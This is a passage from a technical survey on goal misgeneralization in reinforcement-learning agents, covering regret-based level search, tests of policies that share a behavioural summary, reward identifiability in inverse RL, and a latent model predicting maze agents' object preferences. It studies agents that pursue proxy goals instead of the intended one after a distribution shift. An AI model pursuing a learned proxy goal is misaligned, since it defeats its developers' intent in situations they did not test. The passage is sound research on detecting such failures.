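For the policy that walks to the old place, the difference of 15.9 makes the agent explanation about 8 million times more probable. For the policy that wanders, the device explanation is about 14 times more probable. The method can also compare individual goals by calculating how well each explains the path. The destination that explains it best should have a high value in the summary.

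The researchers generated the paths by rule instead of taking them from trained networks. The goal-directed policies followed shortest paths. The failing policy moved at random for up to 50 steps, unless it came across its familiar route, which it then followed to the goal. Real failures may be less clear-cut. For example, an agent might head in a sensible direction and then get stuck.

The probability of an agent also depends on the set of devices considered. In this test, a device responded only to the type of square in front of it, which is too little information for a rule such as "go right and jump over obstacles". A richer set might include a device that explains the same path well, which would lower the probability of an agent. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that sensible weights for the possible goals are hard to choose, and that the calculation quickly becomes infeasible in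 large environments.

Neither Langosco and colleagues nor Shah and colleagues set a formal threshold for low reward, as *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* points out. A natural measure of the loss is the difference between the agent's return and the best possible return on the same level. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use this measure for a different purpose.

### Agents with mixed goals

An agent can pursue both the intended goal and the proxy. Shah and colleagues trained agents in a grid world where they earned a point for each apple and lost one whenever a monster caught them. The agents could also pick up shields, which destroyed a monster on contact but earned no points. Monsters were almost always present during the first 25 steps, so shields were useful.

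One agent was trained only on 25-step episodes and then tested on 200-step episodes. In the longer episodes it often destroyed all the monsters, but afterwards it kept collecting shields instead of apples. It collected more shields and fewer apples than an agent trained on 200-step episodes, but fewer shields than it would have if it had always preferred them. An agent trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like the one trained on 200-step episodes.

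A summary with fixed values for apples and shields, fitted to the first 25 steps, would predict that the agent keeps preferring shields just as strongly. A summary that lets the value of shields depend on whether monsters are present can describe every agent in the experiment. But the short episodes provide almost no data on what the agent does without monsters, so the observer would still have to guess.

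Fixed values can work well when the options are objects in a maze. Brown and Young gave each object one score and used the scores to predict which of two objects an agent would reach more often. The predictions were correct for about 90% of held-out pairs. However, they fitted the scores to other choices on the shifted levels.

### Finding distinguishing levels by their regret

All these tests depend on someone thinking of the right proxy. In 2025, Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied training methods that automatically search for levels that distinguish the goal from its proxy, without requiring anyone to specify the proxy.

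They first showed why ordinary training can leave a policy following a proxy. Suppose that returns lie between 0 and 1 and a share $\alpha$ of the training levels are distinguishing. A policy that always follows the proxy gets the best possible return on the other levels and loses at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average loss is at most $\alpha$. If training only gets within $\varepsilon$ of the best average return, and $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, it may produce this policy. When the share of distinguishing levels rises to $\beta$ in deployment, the policy can lose more than $\beta C$, where $C$ is the margin by which it falls short on each of them. With $\alpha = 0.01$, $\beta = 1$ and $C = 0.5$, it loses at most 0.01 in training but more than 0.5 in deployment.

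The alternative is to train on levels where the current policy has high regret. Regret is the best possible return on a level minus the policy's return. A mouse that runs to the corner has high regret in mazes where the cheese is elsewhere, so the method selects more of those mazes until the mouse learns to find the cheese. In theory, if the policy's worst-case regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum, its return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible on any distribution of the available levels. This guarantee assumes that the policy observes the whole level and that the method always finds the levels with the highest regret.

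The researchers tested this in three games on 13-by-13 grids. The cheese was usually in the top-left corner in one game and on a dish in another, and the third was a version of Keys and Chests. They varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%, and also trained agents with shares of 0% and 100%. They compared ordinary training on randomly drawn levels with two methods based on regret. One keeps a collection of 4,096 high-regret levels and trains on them repeatedly. The other, called ACCEL, also makes small random edits to these levels.

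With ordinary training, agents followed the proxy unless distinguishing levels made up about 10% of the levels in the corner game and Keys and Chests, or about 1% in the dish game. In the corner game, all the regret-based methods prevented this at 1%, and some did at lower shares. When the researchers calculated the exact regret by solving each level and gave it to ACCEL, the method prevented agents from following the proxy in all three games at every share above zero.

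In practice, the best possible return is usually unknown, so the researchers also tried estimating it as the highest return the agent had achieved on the level. This estimate was poor in Keys and Chests, because agents rarely opened many chests by luck when there were only three. With this estimate, ACCEL did worse than ordinary training.

The methods also have trouble with levels that almost never occur. In the main experiments, ACCEL's edits could move walls but not the cheese, so it could make more distinguishing levels only from existing ones. When the researchers allowed edits that moved the cheese, ACCEL succeeded even with no distinguishing levels in the original training distribution. The researchers also tested agents on 122 copies of one maze, each with the cheese on a different square, and even some agents trained with the regret-based methods failed to collect it from certain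 squares.

The percentages depend on the setup. In the dish game, the researchers encoded the dish in six channels of the agent's observation and the cheese in one, to make the proxy easier to learn. With one channel for each, ordinary training was fairly robust even at low shares. Longer training helped a little. At a share of 0.1%, ordinary training gradually overcame the proxy after 200 million steps, but at lower shares, 1.5 billion steps of it did not match the results of most regret-based methods after 200 million.

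Selecting for regret, not just low reward, is important in these methods. When the researchers selected the levels with the lowest return, mazes with unreachable cheese typically made up about 80% of the collection in the corner game, and the agents learned little, even on ordinary levels.

A researcher could adapt the search to test summaries by looking for levels on which summaries that fit the training data equally well make the most different predictions. Regret alone is the wrong criterion because it is high wherever the policy does badly, including on levels where the summary correctly predicts the failure. For the mouse, the search would use the summaries with $c=4$ and $k=4$ to select mazes with the cheese far from the corner. This search can only separate goals that the summaries can express, so it would miss a dependence on a colour channel if no number in the summaries represented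 that channel. The selected levels are also unusually difficult for the summary, so researchers should report its fidelity there separately from its fidelity on randomly drawn shifted levels.

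## Comparing policies that share a summary on training levels

A distinguishing level can show which of two summaries fits a policy, and it can also show that two policies with the same summary are different. Two mice may both have $c = 2$ and $k = 2$ after training, yet one goes to the cheese and the other to the corner once the cheese moves. A rule that predicts behavior from these numbers makes the same prediction for both mice, so it must be wrong about at least one. Policies are matched if their summaries on training levels are the same within measurement error. Comparing matched policies on other levels measures how much the summary leaves out.

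### A lower bound on the error

Let $p_A$ and $p_B$ be the outcome probabilities of two matched policies on some level, and let $q$ be the forecast that the prediction rule makes for both. Total variation distance obeys the triangle inequality, so

$$\mathrm{TV}(p_A, p_B) \;\le\; \mathrm{TV}(p_A, q) + \mathrm{TV}(q, p_B).$$

The forecast's errors for the two policies therefore add up to at least the distance between the policies, so the larger error is at least half that distance.

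Suppose two policies share a summary, but on a CoinRun level with the coin moved, one takes the coin 90% of the time and the other 10%. The distance between them is $\frac{1}{2}(0.8 + 0.8) = 0.8$, so any forecast based on the summary is wrong by at least 0.4 for one of them. A forecast of 50% is wrong by 0.4 for both, while a forecast of 90% is exact for one and wrong by 0.8 for the other. A more flexible prediction rule can't do better, because the summary doesn't distinguish the two policies. The 50% forecast also minimizes the worst-case error under KL divergence, with an error of 0.37 for each policy.

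Over any set of levels, at least one of the two policies also has an average error of at least half the average distance between them. If the match is only approximate, so that the two forecasts differ by 0.05, the bound in the CoinRun example falls from 0.4 to $(0.8 - 0.05)/2 = 0.375$.

For larger groups of matched policies, squared error is easier to work with. The best single forecast is the group's average rate, and its average squared error is the variance of the rates within the group. Suppose the rates at which trained mice reach the cheese have a standard deviation of 0.30 overall, but only 0.10 among mice with the same summary. The summary can then account for at most $1 - 0.10^2/0.30^2 = 89\%$ of the variance between mice.

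Agreement between matched policies does not show that their summary is accurate. If every mouse with a high $c$ runs to the corner, the group has no spread and the forecast is wrong for all of them.

### Which summaries can tell policies apart

A summary fitted to behaviour on training levels cannot separate policies that behave the same way there. In the medical example of Bellot and colleagues, the difference in value between the two treatments after the shift could be anywhere from −1 to 1. The training data narrow that range to −0.4 to 0.8, which includes zero, so they do not determine which treatment the system would choose.

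Different networks can produce the same behaviour on training levels, and summaries built from their weights or activations may tell them apart. These summaries may also separate policies whose differences don't matter. For example, reordering the units in a layer, along with their connections, changes the list of weights but not the network's behaviour on any input. A summary of the weights is useful only if it records differences that affect behaviour after the shift.

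The lower bound also applies to summaries computed from training history, such as those of Brown and Young, whenever agents with the same history but different random seeds behave differently on shifted levels. Modelling the effects of training more accurately would not remove the bound.

### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an agent's reward function from its behaviour, has the same problem. The usual assumption is that the agent acts optimally in a known environment. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from an earlier theorem by Ng and Russell. If $R$ lists the reward for each state, a policy $\pi$ is optimal exactly when

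$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \;\ge\; 0 \quad \text{for every action } a.$$

Here $P_\pi$ and $P_a$ contain the probabilities of moving between states under the policy and under action $a$. The product $(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R$ is the policy's expected total discounted reward from each state, so the condition means that no single change of action would increase that expected reward. Many reward functions usually satisfy this condition.

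Some of these differences, such as adding a constant to every state's reward or multiplying all rewards by a positive number, leave the optimal behaviour unchanged in every environment. Others change the optimal behaviour in some environments outside the training levels. In one of Amin and Singh's grid mazes, an agent always takes the shortest path to a square $x$. It may value only $x$, or it may also place a smaller value on a square $y$ that lies on some of the shortest paths. Its behaviour in a second maze shows that it does value $y$. In a third, the agent goes to $y$, which is at most 4 steps away, instead of $x$, which is at least 11 steps away. This limits how much more it can value $x$ than $y$.

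The ambiguity is larger if rewards can depend on actions as well as states. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out the standard result that behaviour determines such rewards only up to a "shaping" term. Choose any number $\Phi(s)$ for each state and replace the reward $r(s,a)$ with

$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(s') \mid s,a] - \Phi(s),$$

where $s'$ is the next state. Over a long run, the added payments cancel except for $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on the starting state, so they don't affect the agent's choices. In a maze with 100 squares, this leaves 100 numbers undetermined. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, emphasize that several reward functions can fit equally well even with infinite data.

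A second environment helps because the same action can lead to a different state. If someone moves a wall, the amounts added to the reward for each state and action no longer cancel, and some of the alternative rewards stop fitting. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found exactly when two environments determine the reward up to a constant. Each environment leaves one unknown number per state, so with $|S|$ states there are $2|S|$ unknowns. Requiring both environments to give the same reward produces linear equations in these unknowns, and the reward is determined up to a constant if and only if the matrix of these equations has rank $2|S| - 1$.

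Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of environments is enough to recover the reward when part of the state, such as the weather, changes independently of everything else, including the agent's actions. An agent that values sunshine for its own sake behaves just like one that does not, since neither can affect the weather. This gap matters less for predicting behaviour, because an observer does not need to know about preferences that never affect it.

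Restricting the reward to a combination of a few features makes it easier to determine. If the only features are the cheese and the corner, for example, adding one maze with the cheese elsewhere is enough to determine both values. In a simulation with 100 squares, Amin and Singh gave one square a reward of 10 and five squares a reward of 1. Even the best single-maze method misjudged some square's reward by more than 5 on average. When the experimenter can set the effects of actions freely, the number of environments needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. When the choice of mazes is limited, Amin and Singh propose picking the one guaranteed to rule out the most reward functions. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also selects informative environments, to find rewards that remain useful when the dynamics change slightly.

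These results assume that the agent pursues the same reward optimally everywhere, which may not be true of a trained network. As the observer adds mazes, the only rewards that still fit may be constant ones, under which every action is equally good. That would be evidence against describing the policy by fixed rewards. The agents that kept collecting shields after destroying the monsters show how a description with fixed values can fail.

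### Running a matched-policy test

The researcher trains many policies with different seeds, fits a summary to each and groups those whose summaries agree. They then run each group on shifted levels and measure how much its members differ. Varying the network's size or the training algorithm as well would support a broader claim but require more compute. Ramanauskas and Şimşek simplified their maze, which cut training from about 40 GPU hours per agent to 40 minutes. This made large samples practical, and they trained over 1,000 agents in total.

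The tolerance for a match should be based on measurement error. One way to estimate that error is to fit each policy's summary twice, on separate batches of training episodes. Two policies match if their summaries differ no more than two fits for the same policy typically do. A looser tolerance would match policies that already behave differently in training, so a later divergence would be weak evidence about the summary. A stricter one might leave too few matches, and which policies matched would depend more on chance.

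The same policy can get noticeably different results when tested twice. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) describes tests of a low-cost robot arm in which the same trained policy was run twice on the same ten placements. Over 12 such pairs of tests, the number of successes differed by 2 out of 10 on average, and 40 of the 120 placements had a different outcome the second time. Two policies with different outcomes on a third of the placements may therefore differ no more than two tests of one policy.

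The researcher should test all the policies on the same shifted levels and run each policy more than once to subtract the noise. If two identical mice each reach the cheese half the time, their observed rates over 100 episodes will differ by almost 6 percentage points on average. If the observed rates in a group have a standard deviation of 0.12, and noise alone would produce about 0.05, the standard deviation of the true rates is about $\sqrt{0.12^2 - 0.05^2} = 0.11$.

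Noise from a finite set of test cases can account for nearly all of the apparent spread between training runs. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports on two sizes of the language model BERT, each retrained 1,000 times. The smaller model's error rate had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points on the test set, but only an estimated 0.21 points over the distribution of possible test cases. For the larger model, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08. Real differences between runs thus made up about 7% of the variance for the smaller model and 86% for the larger one.

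### Retrained image and language models

The best-known comparisons of this kind come from supervised learning, where a network learns from labelled examples. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies started from the same pretrained model and differed only in the initial weights of the final layer and the order of the training examples. On new examples of the same type as the training data, all 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and pairs of copies gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples on average.

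The researchers then tested the copies on sentences designed to defeat shortcuts such as relying on shared words. For instance, "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". On examples that swap the subject and object like this, accuracy ranged from 0.0% to 66.2%. The least and most accurate copies must disagree on at least 66.2% of these examples, so if both are given the same forecast, it will be off by at least 0.33 on average for one of them.

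The copies diverged much less on other tests. Their accuracy was reasonably consistent in five of the test set's six main categories. A researcher who had tested only those five might have concluded that ordinary accuracy was enough to characterize the models.

*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a later analysis of the same 100 models, which found information in their weights that their accuracy did not reveal. Researchers grouped models together if a path could connect their weights without passing through much worse models. These groups almost matched those based on performance on the difficult sentences. Grouping models by their weights requires no difficult sentences, but someone still has to test a member of each group to learn how it behaves.

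In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call the general problem underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on new data from the training distribution but differ elsewhere. Their simplest example is a model of an epidemic with a transmission rate $\beta$ and an average infectious period $D$. Early case numbers determine only the growth rate $\beta - 1/D$, much as training mazes determine only $c + k$. Values of $\beta$ and $D$ that fit the early cases equally well can predict peaks that differ by orders of magnitude.

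They also retrained image classifiers, 50 copies of one network and 30 of a larger one. The table gives average accuracies, with standard deviations across copies in parentheses.

| Test images | Smaller network | Larger network |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Low contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Brightened | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
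| Objects in unusual settings | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

For the smaller network, pixelation multiplied the spread by more than 20, and brightening by only about three. In the unusual settings, the copies' accuracies differed little, but pairs of copies disagreed on an average of 51% of the images, compared with 16% of ordinary images. Some of this increase is unsurprising, since the copies made more errors and two wrong answers can differ. But large differences on individual cases can occur alongside a small spread in average scores, so a test of matched policies should compare their behaviour on each level.

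D'Amour and colleagues call a procedure underspecified only if the spread between models under stress is large, is hard to predict from ordinary performance, and reflects consistent differences between the models. In their study of sentence judgments, which used 100 models from five separately pretrained versions of BERT, the rank correlation between ordinary accuracy and accuracy on McCoy and colleagues' test was only 0.07. The same check for predictability works for policies. If behaviour on shifted levels closely tracks the small remaining differences between summaries, the tolerance was too loose.

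### Reinforcement learning policies

Few studies directly test matched policies. Most studies that compare policies trained from different seeds match them only on skill or total reward, which is much less demanding than matching a summary of their behaviour.

The closest maze study is by Ramanauskas and Şimşek, whose agents differed only in the seed that set their initial weights and training levels. When agents trained on a yellow line had to choose between a red line and a green line, they split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference. The agents that preferred the green line stayed fully competent, while those that preferred the red line lost some skill. A summary based on training history would produce the same forecast for all of them.

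Even a preference measured on shifted levels does not fully predict another. In a linear fit, agents' preference between red and green lines left 44% of the variation in their preference between the yellow gem and the red line unexplained. Each agent ran on 1,000 levels, so this is unlikely to be mostly noise. Some of it may come from a nonlinear relationship between the two preferences, but some probably comes from real differences between agents with the same preference between red and green lines.

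Robot policies can differ in similar ways. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained policies with different seeds to insert a peg into a hole in simulation. Some learned to drop the peg above the hole and grasp it again at a better angle. This worked in simulation but often failed on the real robot because it required precise timing. To choose between seeds, the paper added noise to the actions in simulation and kept the policy that succeeded most often. Success under noise correlated well with success on the robot, so the perturbation revealed differences that ordinary simulated performance had not.

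*Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues, 2026) measures differences between seeds directly, by calculating how much the action probabilities of two runs diverge, averaged over the states that policies from the same algorithm normally visit. This could serve as a stricter matching criterion than return. But policies that agree in these states may still disagree on shifted levels, where they can encounter quite different states.

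Hussing and colleagues also reduced the divergence by making a policy more random in states where two estimates of future reward disagree, and less random as the estimates converge. Across 18 simulated control tasks, this method cut divergence between runs by about two orders of magnitude without lowering performance. More randomness makes policies more alike partly because it pulls them towards the same uniform distribution. The researchers also note that an algorithm could be perfectly consistent by always returning the same useless policy.

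Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) ran the most direct test in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*. They used a simulated taxi that picks up passengers and delivers them before its fuel runs out. They computed an optimal policy for completing five jobs and trained 100 networks with different seeds to imitate it. They then worked out exactly which states each network could reach and how likely each transition was. Of the 100 networks, 82 behaved identically and always completed all five jobs. This match has no measurement error because it doesn't depend on sampled episodes.

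Gross and colleagues then gave five of the matched policies longer shifts. The table shows each policy's probability of completing every job.

| Policy | 5 jobs | 6 jobs | 7 jobs | 8 jobs | 9 or 10 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 23% | 0% |
| 3 | 100% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 100% | 87.5% | 17.6% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 94% | 0% | 0% |

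With seven jobs, one policy always succeeds and two always fail. A summary of their behaviour on five jobs gives them all the same forecast, so it must be wrong by at least 0.5 for at least one of them. The best single forecast for all five policies is a success rate of 0.42, with a root-mean-square error of 0.45. With nine jobs every policy fails, so testing only nine or ten jobs would have shown no divergence.

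The policies probably failed because the number of completed jobs is one of their inputs, and the longer tasks raised it beyond its range in training. These are capability failures and are not evidence that the policies have different goals. The result shows that identical behaviour can hide important differences. It does not show how often reinforcement learning produces such differences, because the networks learned by imitation.

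The networks did differ internally before the shift. Gross and colleagues ranked the ten inputs by how strongly each affected a network's output, and found that the rankings varied among the 82 policies. At least 21 of the policies had the same ranking as another policy. Running those policies on longer shifts would test whether the ranking, itself a summary of ten numbers, captures the differences that affect behavior.

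### Random levels and searched levels

Matched policies may agree on most shifted levels and diverge on a few. Suppose two mice usually reach the same destination in each of 300 randomly drawn mazes. If they diverged in 1% of all such mazes, the chance of drawing none of those would be $0.99^{300} \approx 0.049$. The test therefore rules out only divergence rates above about 1%, at 95% confidence. With no divergence in $n$ levels, the upper limit on the rate is about $3/n$, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 levels.

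The same calculation applies to seeds. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line and tested them with 11 pairs of objects. Only one agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. If such agents occur once in 512 seeds, a study of 100 seeds has an 18% chance of including one, and about 1,530 seeds are needed for a 95% chance. This rate is very uncertain because it is estimated from a single agent. The researchers also looked for many kinds of unusual behaviour, so they were likely to find something rare.

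Searching for levels where the policies disagree can find rare ones much faster. The researcher can adapt the level search of Abdel Sadek and colleagues to select mazes on which two matched policies differ most, instead of mazes with high regret. One confirmed maze where the policies differ by 0.8 proves that their shared forecast is wrong by at least 0.4 for at least one of them on that maze. If the search finds nothing, it may not have allowed the kind of edit that would reveal a difference.

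A search for levels where two policies differ also picks out levels where they differ by chance. Suppose two identical mice each reach the cheese half the time, and the researcher runs both 10 times in each of 1,000 mazes. In the maze with the largest difference, their observed success rates will typically be about 70 percentage points apart. Researchers should therefore run the policies again on the selected levels and use only the new episodes to measure the difference.

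A level that reveals a flaw in one policy may not affect others. D'Amour and colleagues analysed a simple random-feature network whose independently trained copies have the same error on ordinary data. They could choose a small shift in the inputs that roughly tripled one copy's error but barely changed the others'. Levels found by searching against one pair of mice should be tried on the rest of the matched group before anyone draws general conclusions about the summary.

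If 40 of 50 mazes found by a search show a divergence, the 80% reflects how well the search worked, not how common divergent mazes are. To estimate a rate, the researcher can look for a feature that these mazes share and then sample at random with and without it. Suppose the mice diverge mainly when the cheese is more than 20 steps from the fork, which is true of 2% of random mazes. If the mice diverge in 50 of 100 random mazes with this feature and in none of 300 without it, the estimated overall rate is $0.02 \times 0.5 = 1\%$. Divergences in mazes without the feature could raise this by up to about one percentage point.

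## A ten-number summary tested on 298 maze agents

Brown and Young computed forecasts for 298 agents from the list of objects each had learned to reach, then compared the forecasts with about 8.2 million test episodes. Most studies of shifted behaviour report what agents did after the shift without first computing a forecast for each agent.

### The agents and the test mazes

Each maze is an eight-by-eight grid in which every square has a 20% chance of being a wall. The generator discards mazes with unreachable open squares. It places the agent and the goal at random, so location cannot serve as a proxy as it did for the mouse. The agent receives a 128-by-128-pixel image. It earns 1 for reaching the goal, which ends the episode, and loses 0.1 on every other step.

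A goal is a black, red or blue object in the shape of a cross, diamond, plus or ring, which makes 12 possible goals. Brown and Young trained one agent on each goal for 3 million steps, using PPO. They then made eight copies of each agent and retrained each copy on a different red or black object, which produced 96 two-stage agents. Each colour occupies one channel of the picture, so they expected blue to give the same results as red and left it out as a second goal. The other 190 agents had a distractor, a second object that has no effect on the reward, in at least one stage of training.

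An agent trained on a red cross can succeed by looking for red things, for crosses or for both. The test mazes separate these possibilities by offering two objects, such as a blue cross and a red ring. They also introduce a circle, a hollow diamond and the colour green, for a total of 24 objects and 276 pairs. The researchers ran every agent for 100 episodes with each pair.

### One score per object

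Before predicting the agents' choices, Brown and Young checked whether the choices were consistent enough to summarize. They gave each agent a score for every object and assumed that the difference between two scores determines the odds of choosing one object over the other. If an agent picks A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, it should pick A over C 88% of the time. No set of scores can describe an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

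The researchers calculated the scores with Elo, the system used to rate chess players, in which a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. "Neither" counts as a competitor, so each pair of objects gives three matches. For example, if an agent reaches A in 50% of episodes, B in 30% and neither in 20%, then A beats B by 62.5% to 37.5%, A beats "neither" by 71% to 29%, and B beats "neither" by 60% to 40%. The researchers then shifted all the scores so that "neither" scored zero.

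The scores had a directional accuracy of 89.73% on held-out pairs, with a standard error of 0.18 points across agents. Training did not guarantee this consistency, since an agent trained without distractors had never been in a maze with two objects. The 24 scores are a large simplification, because a complete record of one agent's test behaviour contains 552 independent numbers, two for each pair.

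The scores are averages over many random mazes, and an agent can have stable averages even if its choice in each maze depends on the layout. *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning* (Dorn et al.) found that agents in a simple environment generally pursued a mixture of goals, and looked for subtle environmental features that might determine which goal an agent pursued. One score per object cannot capture such a dependence, and the test cannot detect it because Brown and Young combined the 100 episodes for each pair before scoring the predictions.

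### How training history affected the scores

Brown and Young measured how much an agent valued a feature by averaging its scores for all the objects with that feature. Shapes generally influenced the agents more than colours did. The cross had the strongest effect and black, which is also the colour of the walls, had the weakest. But the balance between shape and colour depended on the shape. An agent trained on a red cross preferred crosses to red objects, while one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds.

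An agent retrained on a new goal continued to value the colour and shape of its old one, even when the new goal had neither. If the two goals shared a feature, retraining made the agent value that feature more, and it learned to value the new goal's other feature much less than it otherwise would have. For example, an agent that already sought red objects gained little interest in crosses when retrained on a red cross. Its reward at the start of retraining sometimes didn't drop at all, because it was already heading for objects like the new goal.

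Agents with more varied training also pursued more kinds of objects. But the scores were negative on average, so most objects attracted the agents only weakly.

### Latent policy gradients

The latent policy gradients method predicts these values from the training history. It represents an agent by a vector $w$ of ten latent numbers. A ten-by-ten saliency matrix $S$ converts them into feature values $Sw$, one for each colour and shape. An object's value $v$ is the sum of its colour and shape values. Under the choice rule used for the mouse, the probabilities of reaching object $a$, object $b$ and neither are proportional to $e^{v_a}$, $e^{v_b}$ and 1.

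To find $w$ for a particular agent, the computer sets all ten numbers to the same starting value $w_0$ and runs a simplified simulation of the agent's training. The simulation contains no mazes. Each stage is a choice between the goal $g$ and nothing, and the probability of choosing the goal is $p = e^{v_g}/(1+e^{v_g})$. The computer adjusts $w$ to increase

$$J = p + \tau\,h(p), \qquad h(p) = -p\ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p).$$

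The first term increases with the chance of reaching the goal. The second is largest when the choice is random, and it keeps $p$ from rising all the way to 1. The parameter $\tau$ sets the balance between them.

The computer takes 100 steps of gradient ascent, which means that each step changes $w$ in the direction that increases $J$ fastest. With $\phi_g$ as a list of ten zeros and ones that marks the goal's colour and shape, this gradient is

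$$\nabla J = (1-\tau v_g)\,p(1-p)\,S^{\mathsf T}\phi_g.$$

The direction $S^{\mathsf T}\phi_g$ stays the same throughout the stage, but the steps shrink to zero as $v_g$ approaches $1/\tau$. If the agent had a second stage of training, the computer continues from the resulting $w$ with the new goal.

A distractor becomes a third option in the simulated choice. Training then raises the values of the goal's features and lowers the values of the distractor's features. If the goal is a red cross and the distractor is a red ring, the two effects on red partly cancel, so the cross shape gains most of the value.

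All agents share the same $S$, $\tau$ and $w_0$. Brown and Young set the entries of $S$ below the diagonal to zero to rule out equivalent rotated versions of the latent numbers. This leaves 55 adjustable entries, for a total of 57 parameters with $\tau$ and $w_0$. An outer loop simulates an agent's training, compares the predicted choices with the observed ones and adjusts the parameters to reduce the KL divergence. The loop goes once through all 82,248 combinations of an agent and a pair of objects.

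### Training as projection

For a stage without a distractor, a formula can replace the 100 steps. The vectors $w$ for which the goal is worth exactly $1/\tau$ form a hyperplane, a flat nine-dimensional surface in the ten-dimensional space. Training moves $w$ to the nearest point on this surface:

$$w_{\text{after}} = w_{\text{before}} + \frac{1/\tau - v_g}{\lVert S^{\mathsf T}\phi_g\rVert^2}\,S^{\mathsf T}\phi_g.$$

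The model assumes that training makes the smallest change to the latent numbers that gives the goal its required value. An agent that already values the goal highly therefore has little left to learn. Brown and Young compare this to the Rescorla–Wagner model of animal conditioning, which predicts that an animal learns little about a new signal if a familiar one already predicts the reward.

The formula also shows how training on one object affects the value of another. If all latent numbers start at zero, an object with features $\phi'$ ends up with the value

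$$v' = \frac{1}{\tau}\cdot\frac{\phi'\cdot SS^{\mathsf T}\phi_g}{\phi_g\cdot SS^{\mathsf T}\phi_g}.$$

The matrix $SS^{\mathsf T}$ therefore measures similarity between features. Its diagonal entries show how strongly each feature affects generalization, and the others show how training on one feature changes the value of another. Here are the entries for two colours and two shapes:

| | Red | Blue | Cross | Ring |
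|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 4.516 | −0.477 | −0.414 | 0.449 |
| Blue | −0.477 | 4.838 | −0.125 | 0.331 |
| Cross | −0.414 | −0.125 | 8.882 | −1.456 |
| Ring | 0.449 | 0.331 | −1.456 | 6.141 |

Langosco and colleagues suggested that agents tend to learn proxies that are simpler or suit the network's built-in biases. The diagonal is a way to measure such biases, at least for these objects and this network.

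### A worked example

Suppose an agent trains on a red cross and then has to choose between a blue cross and a red ring. The fitted $\tau$ is 0.698, so the red cross gets a value of $1/0.698 \approx 1.433$, which corresponds to an 81% chance of reaching the red cross when it is the only object. The 81% comes from fitting choices in two-object mazes, not from measuring success in training.

The denominator of the formula adds up the four entries that link the red cross to itself:

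$$4.516 + 8.882 - 0.414 - 0.414 = 12.570.$$

The numerators do the same for each of the other objects and the red cross:

$$\text{blue cross: } -0.477 - 0.125 - 0.414 + 8.882 = 7.866,$$
$$\text{red ring: } 4.516 - 0.414 + 0.449 - 1.456 = 3.095.$$

The blue cross therefore has a value of $1.433 \times 7.866/12.570 \approx 0.90$, and the red ring has a value of about 0.35. Since $e^{0.90} \approx 2.45$ and $e^{0.35} \approx 1.42$, the predicted chances are about 50% for the blue cross, 29% for the red ring and 21% for neither.

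The fitted starting value is $w_0 = -0.372$, rather than the zero used to keep the arithmetic short. Before any training, this makes red worth −1.11, blue −0.92, ring −0.92 and cross −0.27. Training on the red cross then raises the cross to 1.63 but red only to −0.19. The predictions become 58% for the blue cross, 33% for neither and 9% for the red ring, which is less than a third of its chance with a zero start.

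With the same starting value, the published matrix gives these feature values for agents trained on a red cross, a red diamond or both:

| Training history | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | −0.19 | −0.75 | 1.63 |
| Red diamond | 0.67 | 0.76 | −0.71 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.15 | 0.71 | 0.28 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.13 | 0.30 | 1.30 |

In the third row, the model reproduces the effects of a shared feature. After training on the red diamond, the agent already values red, so it needs to add little value to the cross, which ends at 0.28 compared with 1.63 when it is part of the only goal. The diamond keeps nearly all its value because nothing in the second stage penalizes an interest in diamonds. The red diamond is then worth 1.86 and the red cross 1.43, so the model predicts that the agent will choose its old goal over its most recent one.

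The second row fits less well. The model gives red and the diamond shape similar values, but the real agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red.

### Eight numbers are enough

Brown and Young also fitted versions with between 1 and 32 latent numbers. The error fell up to eight numbers and then levelled off. They kept ten in the main model because this matches the number of colours and shapes.

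This result partly reflects the experiment's design. The ten feature values contain only nine independent numbers, because adding the same amount to every colour's value and subtracting it from every shape's leaves all the objects' values unchanged. Training involved at most four colours and four shapes, so by the same reasoning the simulated training can move $w$ in at most seven independent directions. Agents with more varied training might need longer summaries.

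### Prediction error

The table gives the average KL divergence for the full model, four alternatives and uniform predictions. The full fit uses all the agents to set the parameters, while cross-validation holds out a quarter of them at a time. The last two columns report tests on agents that had a different kind of training from those used to fit the parameters.

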